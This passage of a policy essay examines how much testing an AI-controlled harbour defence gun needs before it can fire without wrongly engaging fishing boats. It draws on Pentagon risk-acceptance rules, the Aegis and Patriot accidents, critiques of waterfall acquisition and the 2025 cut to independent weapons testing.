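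*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) proposes monthly updates to training data so that AI in ship defence does not misidentify targets. Up-to-date examples help, but if each update changes the harbour gun's software and the navy tests it only on new traffic, each version will be replaced after about 1,700 passes by fishing boats. Even if the gun made no errors in those passes, the navy could never rule out an error rate of 36 boats a year. Monthly updates are safe only if the navy also has a good stock of recordings for testing each version, or a second safeguard that the updates do not change.

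### Who accepts the risk that is left

Some risk will remain after testing, and a named official has to accept it before anyone is exposed to it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the head of procurement for the service accepts High risks, an executive who oversees several programmes accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. If an engineer calculates the risk per pass and reports it as Medium, the decision falls to the programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule. The same risk calculated over the gun's life would go to the head of procurement.

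For High and Serious risks, the Department of Defense also requires the formal agreement of a "user representative", who in this case would come from a command that uses the gun. The fishermen have no representative, although they bear nearly all the risk of a mistaken shot. A navy could easily give a say to the harbour master or the fisheries ministry, who probably know things about the fishing fleet that the navy does not.

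If accident reports or experience with similar weapons show that an accepted risk is higher than people thought, an official must accept it again at the new level. This rule is sensible, but it works only if crews report false alarms that hurt nobody, and a tired night watch may be reluctant to report a near miss.

### What testing has looked like in practice

Real programmes have often fallen short of this sequence. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, traces several military accidents to the way the Pentagon bought software. Under this approach, known as the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and the troops who will use it mostly see it at the end. By then, correcting a bad design is slow and expensive.

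The Aegis display on the USS Vincennes did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with older versions of such systems, wanted to include this, but RCA left it out. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the change themselves. Jaffe's managers had some reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading the crew. Such an indicator might have helped the petty officer who reported that the climbing airliner was descending.

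The tests of Aegis were also too easy. Three weeks after the shooting, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on weapons testing that it had researched before the accident. According to the report, threats in the Aegis trials came from a predictable area, and crews could tell one was coming when other aircraft left the range. A crew that knows an attack is coming gets no practice at deciding whether one is happening, so the trials would probably have revealed little about how the crew would treat an airliner.

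Tests can also reveal a fault that nobody then fixes, as happened with Patriot's misclassification of aircraft. Ding describes an earlier Patriot failure, which was a missed interception rather than an accidental engagement. In 1991 Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The system's clock had lost precision because the computer had been running for so long. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. They might have given it higher priority if they had spent a few days with a Patriot battery in the field.

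As a contrast, Ding cites the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with a program that its own developers had built in short cycles with the software's users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the developers had it working properly again within 12 hours.

The argument is persuasive about the accidents, but it does not show how much safer the alternative is. Ding acknowledges that each accident had several overlapping causes, that all his cases are American and that Kabul was a single mission with lower stakes. He does not compare the accidents with waterfall projects that had none. Rapid releases also make it harder to gather the evidence each release needs. To address this, the navy could let fishermen and sailors criticise early versions of the harbour gun, then freeze the software before the long trial. Ding doubts that continuous updating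 suits systems with the highest stakes, such as nuclear command.

Published hazard analyses of military AI are rare. One, by Cruz and four other master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examines AI that advises air and missile defence crews. They imagined three situations: a ballistic missile attack in which the crew distrusts the AI, a drone swarm attacking a ship whose AI was trained on poor data, and two AI systems giving a base contradictory advice. For the ship, they diagrammed how the poor data could let an attack through and how it could lead to an attack on something that was not hostile.

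The students rated the risks with a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, instead of MIL-STD-882E. NIST wrote the framework for the security and privacy of information systems, so it is better suited to hacking and corrupted data than to the risk of killing fishermen. In two of the three situations, the main danger is that an enemy attack succeeds, which is a natural emphasis for people designing missile defences. Anyone adapting the analysis to a harbour would need to spend far more time on innocent contacts. The students recommended that the Pentagon decide how to verify such systems and study their reliability, which suggests that they found no adequate procedure in place in 2021.

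#### American guidance and the 2025 cut

The Pentagon has since written more guidance. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and new tests when the way a system operates changes, for example through machine learning. A December 2024 manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. A February 2025 guidebook covers the earlier, developmental tests of autonomous systems and encourages a mix of live and simulated trials. None of these documents appears to set a general number of error-free trials that a weapon must complete. That is reasonable, since a missile interceptor and a harbour gun encounter very different traffic, but it leaves each programme to decide how much evidence is enough.

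In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to give lawmakers and the secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. Hegseth wrote in a memorandum that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

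The army, navy and air force still run their own operational tests, so weapons are still tested despite the cut, and there may well have been some duplication. But the office was valuable because its staff did not need any particular weapon to succeed. Outsiders pointed out that Aegis crews could guess when a test was about to start, and a service that wants money for its new ship has little reason to look for such weaknesses in its tests. Halving the number of independent reviewers just as weapons with learned software become more common seems a poor way to save money.

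### When there is a war on

Commanders can object that an enemy will not wait for 600,000 clean passes. The objection has support at the top of the Pentagon, where ARI reports that Hegseth has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". It is partly right, because sailors may die while engineers test a gun that would have saved them. Those deaths count as much as deaths caused by a gun deployed too early.

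But the amount of testing depends on how many mistakes the navy is willing to risk. If E harmless contacts will pass in a given period, and the navy will tolerate k wrongful engagements in that time, the number of clean passes it needs is:

n = 3 × E / k

The table applies this formula to several ways of operating the gun. "Break-even" is the point at which a gun that stops 99 per cent of attackers does as much harm as good under the ten-to-one weighting. Wartime again means 1,000 attacks a year and half the usual fishing traffic.

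| Use of the gun | Harmless passes | Wrongful engagements tolerated | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year in peacetime | 200,000 a decade | 1 a decade | 600,000 |
| All year in peacetime, break-even | 20,000 a year | 9.9 a year | About 6,000 |
| All year in wartime, break-even | 10,000 a year | 99 a year | About 300 |
| Only during attack alerts | 2,000 a decade | 1 a decade | 6,000 |

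In wartime, 11 days without an error, with firing disabled, would show that the gun probably does more good than harm. The one-sensor gun would have a 95 per cent chance of failing that test. In most wars a navy could spare 11 days, especially as a sailor could keep approving shots in the meantime. But requiring only that the gun do more good than harm is a very low standard. It would allow the navy to kill the crews of 99 fishing boats a year, and it does not settle whether firing on any one of those boats would be lawful.

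The last row of the table supports the usual reply to the objection, which is that a gun with a narrower job needs less evidence. If the gun is switched on only during alerts, when perhaps 200 fishing boats pass each year, the test requires 6,000 clean passes instead of 600,000. Ordinary traffic would provide that many in under four months.

The 6,000 passes have to resemble those that occur during an alert. If crews behave differently when sirens are sounding, only passes made during alerts count, and at 200 a year the navy would again need 30 years to collect enough. Restricting the hours when the gun may fire therefore saves less testing than it seems to. Restricting its targets is more dependable. If the gun may fire only at contacts faster than 60 knots, hardly any fishing boat could be a target, and the navy mainly has to test whether the gun measures speed correctly and avoids confusing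 one contact's track with another's. However, this limit would also prevent the gun from firing at an attacker travelling at 40 knots.

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document for each system that lists its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. A certificate issued that early could not cover a harbour nobody had surveyed, but a commander in a hurry could learn from it that the manufacturer had never tested the gun near fishing boats.

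ARI also argues that safeguards become harder to add once a weapon is in service, because units come to depend on it. A navy that deploys the gun early in an emergency could guard against this by authorizing it only until a set date, recording every contact from the first day, and requiring a new decision based on those recordings to keep using the gun after that date.
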